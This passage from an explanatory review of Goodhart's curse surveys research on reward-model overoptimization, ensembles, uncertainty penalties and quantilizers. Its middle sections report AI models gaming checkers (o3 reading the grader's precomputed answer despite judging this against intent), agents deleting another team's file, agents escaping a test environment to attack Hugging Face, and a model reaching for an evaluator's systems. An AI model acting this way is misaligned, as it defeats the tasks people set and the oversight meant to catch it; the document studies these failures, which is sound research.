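They also had language models judge real code without running it. Using the weaker judge to pick the better of two programs achieved 84% of the benefit a perfect judge would have, but using it to pick the best of 32 achieved only 73%. The stronger judge fell from 86% to 82%, which could have been chance. These figures measure the share of the possible benefit achieved, which can fall even while V rises.

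Random errors seem less harmful. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small language model answered 512 school mathematics questions 32 times each, and a checker chose among the answers. The experimenters made the checker worse by reversing some of its verdicts at random.

| Checker | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None (a single answer) | 21% |
| Perfect | 77% |
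| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53% |
| 30% reversed | 29% |
| 50% reversed | 21% |
| Checks only the answer's format | 21% |

Random mistakes removed the benefit of selection but did not make the result worse than a single answer. The format checker measured a real property of the answers, but it was no better than chance at finding correct ones.

A checker's mistakes matter most on hard questions. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) finds that when a checker can only accept or reject each answer, accuracy reaches a ceiling as the number of samples grows. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones, and the system picks at random among the accepted answers. If the model is right half the time, 98% of accepted answers are right. If it is right one time in a hundred, only about a third of accepted answers are right, and more sampling doesn't change that.

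*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in practice. Human experts rechecked answers that an automatic checker had approved, and found more mistaken approvals on questions where the language model had needed more attempts to get an answer approved. A developer who keeps sampling answers to a hard question until one passes is therefore collecting answers where the checker is least reliable.

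### More comparisons and repeated rounds

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how much adding comparisons helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples. The highest gold reward they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

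Their explanation starts from a simple model in which each answer's gold reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers and gives no information about any others. Optimization therefore can't be expected to do better than the best of those 2M answers, whose expected gold reward is about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average. The simple model largely ignores a real reward model's ability to generalize to answers it has never seen, but the rule still fitted the measurements closely.

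Adding comparisons brings small returns. If gold reward were exactly proportional to the square root of the logarithm, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. The exact form is uncertain, since a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy, though the larger proxies favored the square root. The practical advice is to let the permitted KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because the proxy's data can't support optimization beyond that.

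Developers can also collect new comparisons as the language model changes. Gao and colleagues worked out what their reinforcement-learning formula implies if k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, with a new reward model for each round. One round adds (d/k)[α − β ln(d/k)], so all k of them give

gold reward = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The extra term, βd ln k, reduces the damage that β describes and does not change α. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the total distance is the sum of the distances from each round. The calculation can't hold for very large k, because the predicted improvement would grow without limit.

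Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter language model and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, gold reward collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. Best-of-n sampling would need about 10⁸⁷ samples to reach that divergence. By the fourth round, gold reward stayed positive even at high KL divergence when the researchers restarted the language model from its original state each round. Most of the improvement had come by the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

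Training each new reward model on the comparisons from every round worked best, partly because this provided more data. But using only the latest comparisons also gave much better results than a single round, so it probably also helped that the comparisons were recent. Similarly, in Reddy and Karmakar's program worlds, checking 150 programs with high proxy scores improved the proxy more than checking 1,500 random ones, because selecting for high scores had already found many of its worst mistakes. The advantage disappeared on real code, where the proxy was too poor for its highest-scoring programs to be informative.

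Restarting the language model mattered. When Wolf and colleagues continued from where the previous round ended, the model overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth, even though it was training against newer reward models. These rounds ran well past the peak, so they were not a fair test of the 2022 formula, which divides a fixed distance into short steps. Still, the result means that correcting the proxy may not undo what a language model has already learned from the proxy's mistakes.

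## Whether more capable systems exploit more errors

Yudkowsky predicted that Goodhart's curse would get worse as AI became more powerful. OpenAI's 2022 experiment only partly supported this prediction. Harder optimization eventually lowered V, but the larger language model overoptimized no more than the smaller one.

These results don't conflict, because "more powerful" can mean several things, and the curse could get worse in one case and less severe in another. The same system might search harder for high U, through more samples, longer training or more reasoning. A more capable model might get the same training against the same U. Or developers might improve U along with the model, as AI companies generally try to do.

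### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early test of the prediction in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents by reinforcement learning in four simulations: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID, blood-sugar control for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed versions of U for these simulations. Some weighted the right considerations incorrectly. Others measured the wrong thing, such as average speed instead of commuting time, and one monitored traffic only near a merge.

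They varied capability by changing the agent's neural network size, training time, action precision and observation quality. They tested network size most thoroughly, using all nine proxies and a range of parameter counts that spanned a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation.

Larger networks tended to achieve a higher U, but V fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway, and U was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the cars already on the highway far outnumbered the ones waiting. But the people on the ramp were stuck, and the average commute became much longer.

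A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning. Pan and colleagues tested automatic detectors that try to catch bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent, but every detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. Checking the correlation between U and V would not have helped much either, because it was strongly positive in most cases, including some where V fell.

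The other ways of varying capability mostly gave similar results, though Pan and colleagues tried each in only one simulation. More precise driving lowered V without raising U. Longer training on Riverraid first raised V and then lowered it. The proxy appears to be one that larger networks did not exploit, so more training can lower V where a larger network does not.

Greater capability was sometimes harmless. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and V was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points.

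Two of the five failures also depend on how the researchers defined V. In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. V fell because it included a political cost that U left out. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and V was the cost of treatment. These are "subset" proxies in Neth's sense, and the larger networks did well at everything U measured. Since Pan and colleagues deliberately made their proxies wrong, their results do not test Yudkowsky's claim that even an unbiased U would cause problems.

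OpenAI's researchers may have seen no effect because their two language models differed in size by only a factor of five, and a sudden drop could easily lie outside that range. Their models had also learned to write reasonable answers before the optimization began, whereas Pan and colleagues' agents learned everything from the flawed reward.

### Size, training and reasoning in language models

More recent work studies *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task's checker instead of doing the task as intended. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) compares models of different sizes and finds a threshold like the ones in the traffic simulations. Its measure of hacking was 0.48 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.65 for one with 14 billion, while smaller models showed little. Hacking appeared only in models that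 could also predict, when questioned directly, what the checker would accept, which suggests that a model must be able to predict its checker fairly well before it can exploit it.

Training can also affect how often models exploit errors. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something unintended, such as recording an invalid sale to meet a quota or inventing a summary of a missing article. They tested four open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. This kind of hacking rose in all four, by 32% to 170%. On average it rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training had involved code.

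The two models in each pair share a starting model, which removes many of the differences between products. But reinforcement learning both makes a model more capable and rewards it for high proxy scores, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Before the extra training, some of the models had trouble getting far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Part of the increase may therefore come from new ability rather than a greater inclination to cheat.

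The size of the increase also depends heavily on the test. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 cheated 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a version of it trained by reinforcement learning, cheated 13.9% of the time, a 23-fold increase. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found an increase of only 56% between DeepSeek-V3 and R1, a model closely related to R1-Zero.

Varying how much a model reasons at the time of use gives a cleaner comparison, because the model stays the same. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested hacked more with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced hacking. The two Claude models hacked most, or tied for most, with no reasoning.

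Best-of-n sampling uses all its extra computation to find a higher U. A model that reasons for longer may find a shortcut, but it may also decide against using it, so its extra computation is not purely a search for errors.

### Models that recognize the problem

Understanding better what people want may not stop capable models from exploiting errors. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports evidence of this in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program, and o3 wrote one that returned the answer the grading software had already calculated. When METR then asked whether this plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten.

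Instructions did little to stop the cheating. On another task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of 20 attempts, and this did not change when METR added "Please do not cheat." The rate rose to 95% when METR asked o3 to use methods the task's designer had probably intended, though with so few attempts the rise could be due to chance. o3 had enough information about V to recognize a violation, but it did not reliably act on that information.

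METR had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more often than earlier models but had not measured the overall frequency. A smaller test, *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, found that o3 hacked more than OpenAI's earlier o1-preview. Anthropic's models showed no such trend. Claude 3.7 hacked more than both its predecessor, Claude 3.5, and the later Claude Opus 4.

METR points out that models receive no reward during these tests, so cheating there is evidence of habits they learned in training. Yudkowsky's argument is about a system that searches directly for high U, but a habit learned from one flawed checker can appear without such a search. Further training can also weaken the habit while the model's abilities keep growing.

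### Cheating rates across products

The newest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using. The figures below come from Gray Swan and Faisal.

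| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Capability alone doesn't determine how often models cheat. If it did, GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, should be near the bottom of this table instead of at the top. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5) but far too narrow to explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

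The table does not show that capability makes models more honest, either. The products differ in training data, reward models and how hard their developers worked to remove cheating, as well as in capability. In cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and the rate showed no clear trend with capability. AISI concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, have a substantial effect on cheating.

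Cheating rates can also change greatly when the model stays the same. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents worked on coding and similar problems with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

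The wording of the instructions also has a large effect on cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. A ranking of models under one set of instructions might therefore not hold under another.

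Graders differ in what they catch, too. Kouremetis notes that NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs it examined from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. NIST warns that its figures show what its detection tool found and are not absolute claims about any model. METR compared two detection methods on the same runs, and each missed cases the other caught. A low rate can also mean cheating has become harder to detect. METR warned in 2025 that penalizing only the cheating a monitor detects could encourage subtler cheating.

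### Why harder tasks change the answer

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, describes the results on whether more capable models hack more often as "mixed". Researchers at the coding company Cursor found that they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. More capable models also generally hacked more often on a benchmark called ImpossibleBench, except among Claude models, but less often on another benchmark, SpecBench.

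The difficulty of the tasks may explain some of this disagreement. A more capable model is better at finding shortcuts, but it needs them less often because it can do more tasks properly. Suppose that two models always try to solve a task honestly and look for a shortcut only if they fail. When they look, the weaker model finds one 30% of the time and the stronger model 90% of the time. On ordinary tasks, the weaker model solves 20% honestly and the stronger one 90%, so the weaker model cheats more often (24% of tasks against 9%). On hard tasks, they solve none and 20%, so the stronger model cheats more often (72% against 30%).

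| | Cheating on ordinary tasks | Cheating on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 24% | 30% |
| Stronger model | 9% | 72% |

The stronger model cheats less than half as often as the weaker one on ordinary tasks and more than twice as often on hard ones. Although both models are equally disposed to cheat, a benchmark could show either one cheating more, depending on how hard its tasks are.

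Real models don't follow a rule this simple, but some evidence fits it. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that did not hack on standard tasks could start doing so on harder versions. METR found that o3 cheated in only 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks, HCAST, but more than 43 times as often on another, RE-Bench. METR suggested that RE-Bench's greater difficulty might be one reason, though o3 could also see the whole scoring program there. People tend to give stronger models harder work, so even if newer models cheat less on a fixed set of tasks, they may not cheat less in use.

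### When the proxy improves too

Developers can also use better models to build better checkers. Larger reward models withstood optimization better in OpenAI's 2022 experiment, so a developer who enlarged the reward model along with the language model might see less overoptimization.

Size alone does not make a proxy reliable, however. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of answers, one good and one that exploits a common weakness. The models preferred the good answer between 68% and 84% of the time, and the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories. One model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time when the bad one had its expressions of uncertainty removed. OpenAI's researchers trained reward models of different sizes in the same way, but these eight came from different developers, and their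 training evidently mattered more than their size.

Wang and colleagues try to explain why reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter, though the measurements leave it unclear whether it does. They argue that a reward reduces many considerations to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score, and a model under strong optimization will drift toward whichever is easier to produce. Their mechanism also depends on how far the model's abilities exceed its checker's. Rogero cites researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team who found that hacking grows more common as coding agents become too capable for checkers to verify their work.

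Comparing successive products gives some idea of whether developers are keeping up, though it cannot isolate the effect of capability because other things may also change between versions. On Gray Swan's tests, the cheating rate fell from 14.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5.

### Fewer exploits can still do more harm

Yudkowsky also predicted that a more powerful AI would find smaller loopholes, and the evidence for this is stronger. Rogero traces a progression that starts with a simulated boat that circled to collect power-ups instead of finishing its race. It ends in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently looking for answers to the test. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

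This change reflects greater access as well as greater ability. The boat could only steer around a game, whereas the agents had tools and found a way onto the internet. But using that access to break into a company still required considerable skill.

A cheating rate counts an invented summary and a break-in equally, so, as AISI points out, the consequences of cheating could grow even if its frequency stayed the same. A configuration error had made one of AISI's tests impossible to solve, and a model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed because AISI had secured those systems well.

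## Whether an AI's uncertainty about its goal protects against the curse

To make an AI less likely to do harm by confidently pursuing mistakes in U, its makers could have it treat U as an uncertain estimate of V, improve the estimate as it learns, and avoid options it is unsure about. In *Goodhart's Curse*, Yudkowsky agrees that anyone would want to do this, but he objects that people still have to define what it means to "treat U as an estimate of V", and that optimization will magnify a mistake in that definition too.

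### The target between U and V

Yudkowsky adds a third quantity, T, the target that people formally give the AI in the hope that it means V. T might be whatever goal a certain learning procedure would extract from a set of labeled examples. The AI doesn't know T fully at first, so it works with U, which is now its current estimate of T. The error then has two parts:

U − V = (U − T) + (T − V).

As the AI gathers evidence, U converges on T. This closes the first gap, so the AI stops choosing outcomes just because it has overestimated how well they meet the target. But learning doesn't narrow the second gap, between T and V, because T is what the AI is trying to estimate. If people defined T badly, a perfect estimate of T reproduces their mistake, and the search still favors outcomes where T is higher than V.

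Some people hope that "moral uncertainty" will cover this second gap. An AI that is unsure which goal is right can avoid options that might be very bad. If people forgot to tell it about some kind of situation, it should notice that it knows little about T there and avoid that situation. This works only if the AI is uncertain about T wherever U is far above V. So its uncertainty is also a proxy, and a wide search will tend to find the places where that proxy fails.

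### The brain-scan example

In Yudkowsky's example, people tell an AI that human values depend on human brains in some particular way, and this definition is called T. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it is very unsure about T. Human behavior is evidence about T because brains produce it, so if someone warns the AI that killing the housecat is bad, it takes the warning into account.

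Later, the AI scans a human brain in molecular detail and resolves all its uncertainty. T, as people defined it, is highest when the AI feeds humans heroin, because that is what their brains "maximally want". People shout "stop!", but the AI already knows everything about the brain that the definition requires, so it learns nothing new about T from the shouting.

An example with invented numbers shows how the protection disappears. Suppose the AI scores two options, each as its average estimate of T minus one standard deviation, and picks the one with the higher score.

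| Option | Estimate of T before the scan | Cautious score | T after the scan | Cautious score | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook dinner | 5 ± 1 | 4 | 5, certain | 5 | 5 |
| Give heroin | 20 ± 30 | −10 | 100, certain | 100 | −100 |

Before the scan, the AI cooks dinner, even though heroin has the higher average estimate. After the scan, it follows the same cautious rule and gives people heroin. T was already wrong before the scan, but the AI's ignorance prevented the worst consequences. Anyone who tested it then would have seen a careful system that listened to objections.

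The example assumes that T is wrong. If T were right, the scan would make the AI safer. The example also assumes that objections matter to the AI only as evidence about brains. People could instead write a definition in which objections count for their own sake, but they would have to get that definition right.

### Two failures and the cost of more caution

Yudkowsky describes two kinds of region that the search could select despite the AI's caution. In the first, the AI thinks it knows T better than it does. Bayesian shrinkage has the same weakness when an agent underestimates the noise in a few of its estimates. In the second, the AI is rightly sure about T, but T is far above V. He thinks the second kind is especially likely once the AI is smarter and has more evidence, so caution may protect people less as the AI becomes more powerful.

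The AI's makers might respond by choosing a T that even a superintelligence could never be certain about. Yudkowsky replies that if the uncertainty can't be resolved, the AI can never get strong evidence about T, so it would again ignore people shouting "stop!" This doesn't follow, because evidence can change a probability without settling the question. But his conclusion would eventually hold for an AI that had learned all it could from the evidence, because shouting couldn't reduce the uncertainty that remained.

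Another option is to make the uncertainty so broad that something close to V is among the possibilities, and have the AI avoid anything that might be bad according to any of them. Yudkowsky worries that an AI cautious enough never to be wrongly sure might never act, since nearly every action is bad according to some conceivable goal. He also worries that programmers might find the caution such a nuisance that they disable it in cases that seem safe. The search would then exploit any flaw in how they defined "safe-seeming".

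He concludes that unless the AI's uncertainty is perfectly conservative, the AI will sometimes be overconfident, and the curse will select those cases. This shows how the protection can fail, but not how often it does. An imperfect safeguard could still remove most of the bad options that a real search would reach.

### Disagreement as a warning

The closest experiments replace a single reward model with an *ensemble*, a group of reward models trained on the same task from different random starting points. The models' scores should differ more where the training data don't determine the answer, so the size of the differences serves as a measure of uncertainty.

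Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores:

- **Mean:** the average score.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
- **Variance-penalized:** the average score minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

They followed the design of OpenAI's 2022 experiment, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five much smaller reward models, with 44 million parameters in the main tests. All five were trained on the same comparisons and differed only in the random starting values of their output layer and the order of their training data. In some runs the researchers reversed 25% of the labels, because human judges often disagree at least that much.

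With best-of-n sampling, the worst-case and variance-penalized scores prevented overoptimization up to 12,500 samples, while the mean score did so only when the labels were clean. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious scores only reduced overoptimization. Adding a KL penalty with a small weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably worsening the final answers. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a weight of 0.2, which made the answers considerably worse.

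Coste and colleagues also measured how much the reward models disagreed during training with noisy labels. The variance among them grew about 2.5 times when the language model optimized their mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. Optimizing the mean therefore moved the language model toward answers on which the reward models disagreed, much as Yudkowsky predicts for badly learned regions, and the penalty reduced this shift.

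In this experiment, however, T and V are the same. The labels come from the gold model, which is V by definition, and reversing a quarter of them at random doesn't change which answer would be labeled better most of the time. Coste and colleagues therefore tested only whether uncertainty can protect against the gap between U and T, and in their setting it mostly did.

### When every model makes the same mistake

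Using the worst-case score prevents overoptimization as long as at least one model in the ensemble does not overrate the answer. Suppose three reward models score two bad answers with a true value of 2 each and a good answer with a true value of 6.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Worst case | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, models disagree | 9, 9, 3 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Bad, models share an error | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
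| Good | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The mean score ranks both bad answers above the good one. The worst-case score moves the first bad answer below the good one but leaves the second on top. Penalizing variance doesn't lower the second one either, because its scores have no variance.

Nor does any compromise between these rules. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three follow from one formula:

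combined score = −β ln(average of e^(−R/β)),

where R is each model's score and a smaller β means more caution. A very large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the worst case. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula gives the variance-penalized score, with λ = 1/(2β). With β = 1, the first bad answer gets about 4.1, which is below the good answer. The second gets 8 whatever β is.

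Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (2023) looked for shared errors in practice in *Helping or Herding?*. They used human comparisons for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. For a third task, summarizing news, the reward measured whether the summary was consistent with the article. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, then trained five reward models from each pretrained model. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining.

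The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons, but they often ranked different outputs first. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 16 Reddit summaries, they picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 40% if they didn't. Separately pretrained models therefore made more varied errors, and they also formed better ensembles. When the reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, using the mean score for ensembles, a larger reward model scored the pick above the starting model's summary 90.0% of the time with separately pretrained ensembles, 87.3% with ensembles that shared pretraining and 85.3% with single models.

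The worst-case score did slightly worse than the mean here, at 88.3% for separately pretrained ensembles. Scoring by the worst case may have mattered less because the search covered only 64 samples, compared with 12,500 in the earlier study.

Reinforcement learning optimized more strongly against the reward models. The next table gives the larger reward model's scores for Reddit summaries written by models trained against the smallest reward models. For ensembles, the training reward was the mean of the members' scores.

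| Weight of the KL penalty | Single model | Ensemble, shared pretraining | Ensemble, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

All three got worse when the researchers lowered the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01, though the separately pretrained ensemble declined much less. None of the three declined this way with the largest reward models.

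Eisenstein and colleagues then found five flaws that ensembles did not prevent, because every model in the ensemble rewarded them. On the assistant task, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the training data to roughly 50%. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the original post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

The lists fit Yudkowsky's first kind of failure. They were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers in the training data, so the reward models had little basis for favoring them, yet the models agreed with one another. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

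The news summaries look more like the second kind. A short, vague summary is less likely to contradict the article, so the reward models may have been right about T. But people also want summaries to be informative, and T left that out, so more accurate reward models would not have solved the problem.

### The limits of adding more models

If every model overrates an answer by 6 points, the scores are the same as if the answer were 6 points better. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives a general proof that no calculation using only the models' scores can identify a shared error. Finding one requires outside evidence, such as a checkable answer, or an assumption about how the models go wrong.

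Adding models has limited value for the same reason. If each of J models has error variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of their mean error is

σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

As J grows, this falls toward ρσ² instead of zero. In one test, Afrin and Shihab found that four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to at most 1.8 independent ones. The true equivalents may be higher, because they measured errors against another AI judge, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all four.

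Averaging still removes the errors that differ between models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains in proxy reward carry over to gold reward if the two are close enough on average, and uses this to explain why ensembles help. In a test by Afrin and Shihab, five judges scored 32 answers to each of a set of school mathematics questions. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge, though the difference was within the margin of error. Ranking answers by the lowest of their five scores gave 10.8%, too close to the result for averaging to show which method is better. About 37% of the questions had at least one correct answer among the 32, so every method picked a wrong answer for most of the questions it could have got right.

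Using models from different developers isn't enough either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the average verdict of evaluators from four model families. Accuracy on school mathematics questions rose at first, then fell while the average verdict kept improving. However, an average doesn't penalize disagreement, so a worst-case score might have tracked accuracy for longer.

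### How closely the experiments match the argument

Neither Coste and colleagues nor Eisenstein and colleagues cite the Arbital page, and ensembles were already a common way to estimate uncertainty in machine learning. Both studies are still relevant to Yudkowsky's argument because they penalize or average out uncertainty and then optimize hard against the result.

Neither study tests his claim that the protection fades as the AI learns. The reward models stay fixed while the language model trains, so nothing like the brain scan takes place. A much closer test, which neither study was designed to run, would give an ensemble more and more comparisons. Its members would probably come to agree, including about anything that human judges consistently get wrong, and the worst-case score would then no longer reveal those mistakes.

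The experiments also provide little evidence about whether enough caution would stop an AI from acting, because best-of-n sampling always returns an answer, however low the scores are. Coste and colleagues note that the worst-case score can reduce performance, but they found no large loss in practice.

### Newer measures of uncertainty

Researchers have since looked for better signals than disagreement. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to give a range of plausible scores, and use separate data to set how wide the ranges should be. They tested it on the half of the answers with the narrowest ranges. On one dataset, the predicted scores explained 79% of the variation in the real scores, compared with 63% when they used an ordinary ensemble to select the answers.

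Pan, Yang and colleagues did not optimize a language model against these ranges in their experiments. They warn that the ranges may be unreliable if training moves the answers far from the original data, which is the situation that matters most for Goodhart's curse.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison by researchers at ETH Zurich, tested four common ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty and found that none was consistently best. Improvements diminished as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence, although smaller models were also slightly overconfident when they predicted a preference with high confidence. This is some evidence that a more capable model won't necessarily estimate its own uncertainty better. The study didn't include reinforcement learning either.

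In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) did test their method under optimization, and it produced the largest gains of these studies. They measured how unfamiliar an answer was instead of how much several models disagreed about it. They trained a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. When the predictor did badly on a new answer, that answer was probably unusual, so they subtracted a penalty from its reward. Unlike an ensemble, this method can catch an answer that every reward model would overrate, if the answer looks unusual.

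The experiment used best-of-512 sampling with a 3-billion-parameter language model on three sets of questions. The predictor had been trained only on answers to the first set.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH-Hard) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

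On school mathematics, the combined score also beat 79.3%, the reward model's best result at any number of samples. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer had also ignored the required format, so some of the improvement may come from favoring answers in the usual format.

On the two harder sets, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward worked best. This is an extreme form of caution, but the system can still give useful answers because a language model's typical answers are often reasonable. This approach would be much less useful for a task that needed an unusual solution.

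Yu and colleagues also found that a predictor can learn too well. Their full-size predictors reproduced the reward model's representations more accurately than the simplified ones did, but led to slightly worse final answers (78% to 80% correct on school mathematics, against 81% to 82%). The researchers suggest that the full-size predictors did well even on unfamiliar answers, so their errors no longer gave much warning. This resembles the brain scan only loosely, since the predictor wasn't learning what people want, but in both cases better learning weakened the warning without correcting the reward.

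## Limiting how hard the proxy is optimized

An AI can be cautious about uncertain scores and still search at full strength. Its makers could instead assume that U contains undiscovered errors and have the AI search less hard, so that it is less likely to reach them. *Goodhart's Curse* suggests two ways to do this. Mild optimization avoids looking for the most extreme solution. A conservative strategy keeps to plans and outcomes that resemble ones people have already approved, which leaves a much smaller space to search. Yudkowsky warns that a powerful search may find any loophole in how people define "mild" or "conservative".

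### Defining "mild" and "conservative"

Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes an AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints one car and stops. Suppose the AI's makers try to get this behavior by setting U to 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that a second pink car adds nothing. An AI that maximizes expected U still has a reason to paint more cars, because doing so might raise the probability that at least one is pink from 0.999 to 0.9999.

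The makers could instead tell the AI to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. This allows a mild plan but doesn't require one, since turning the galaxy into pink cars would also meet the threshold. Building a second AI that maximizes without restraint would meet it too, and might be the easiest plan. Arbital treats this last loophole as the main unsolved part of the problem.

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* explains the other approach with a number puzzle. In the puzzle, 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category, and 4, 14 and 28 don't. The simplest rule is "odd numbers", which also admits −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹. A conservative learner prefers a rule that is fairly simple but admits few new cases, such as "prime numbers between 3 and 19". Similarly, an AI that has seen five good burritos should learn a concept of "burrito" narrow enough to exclude poisoned ones, even if nobody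 thought to mention poison. A conservative planner would buy the ingredients and cook them instead of inventing a machine that assembles burritos from molecules. If an unusual step looked much better, the AI could ask a person to check it.

A conservative version of the smile maximizer would produce smiles only on real human faces and only by familiar means, which include giving people heroin. This is much closer to what people want than molecular smiley faces, but a conservative boundary can still include terrible outcomes.

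### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a form of mild optimization with a mathematical guarantee in a 2016 workshop paper. Her *quantilizer* starts with a trusted distribution over actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a human is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected U, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random with probability proportional to its original weight.

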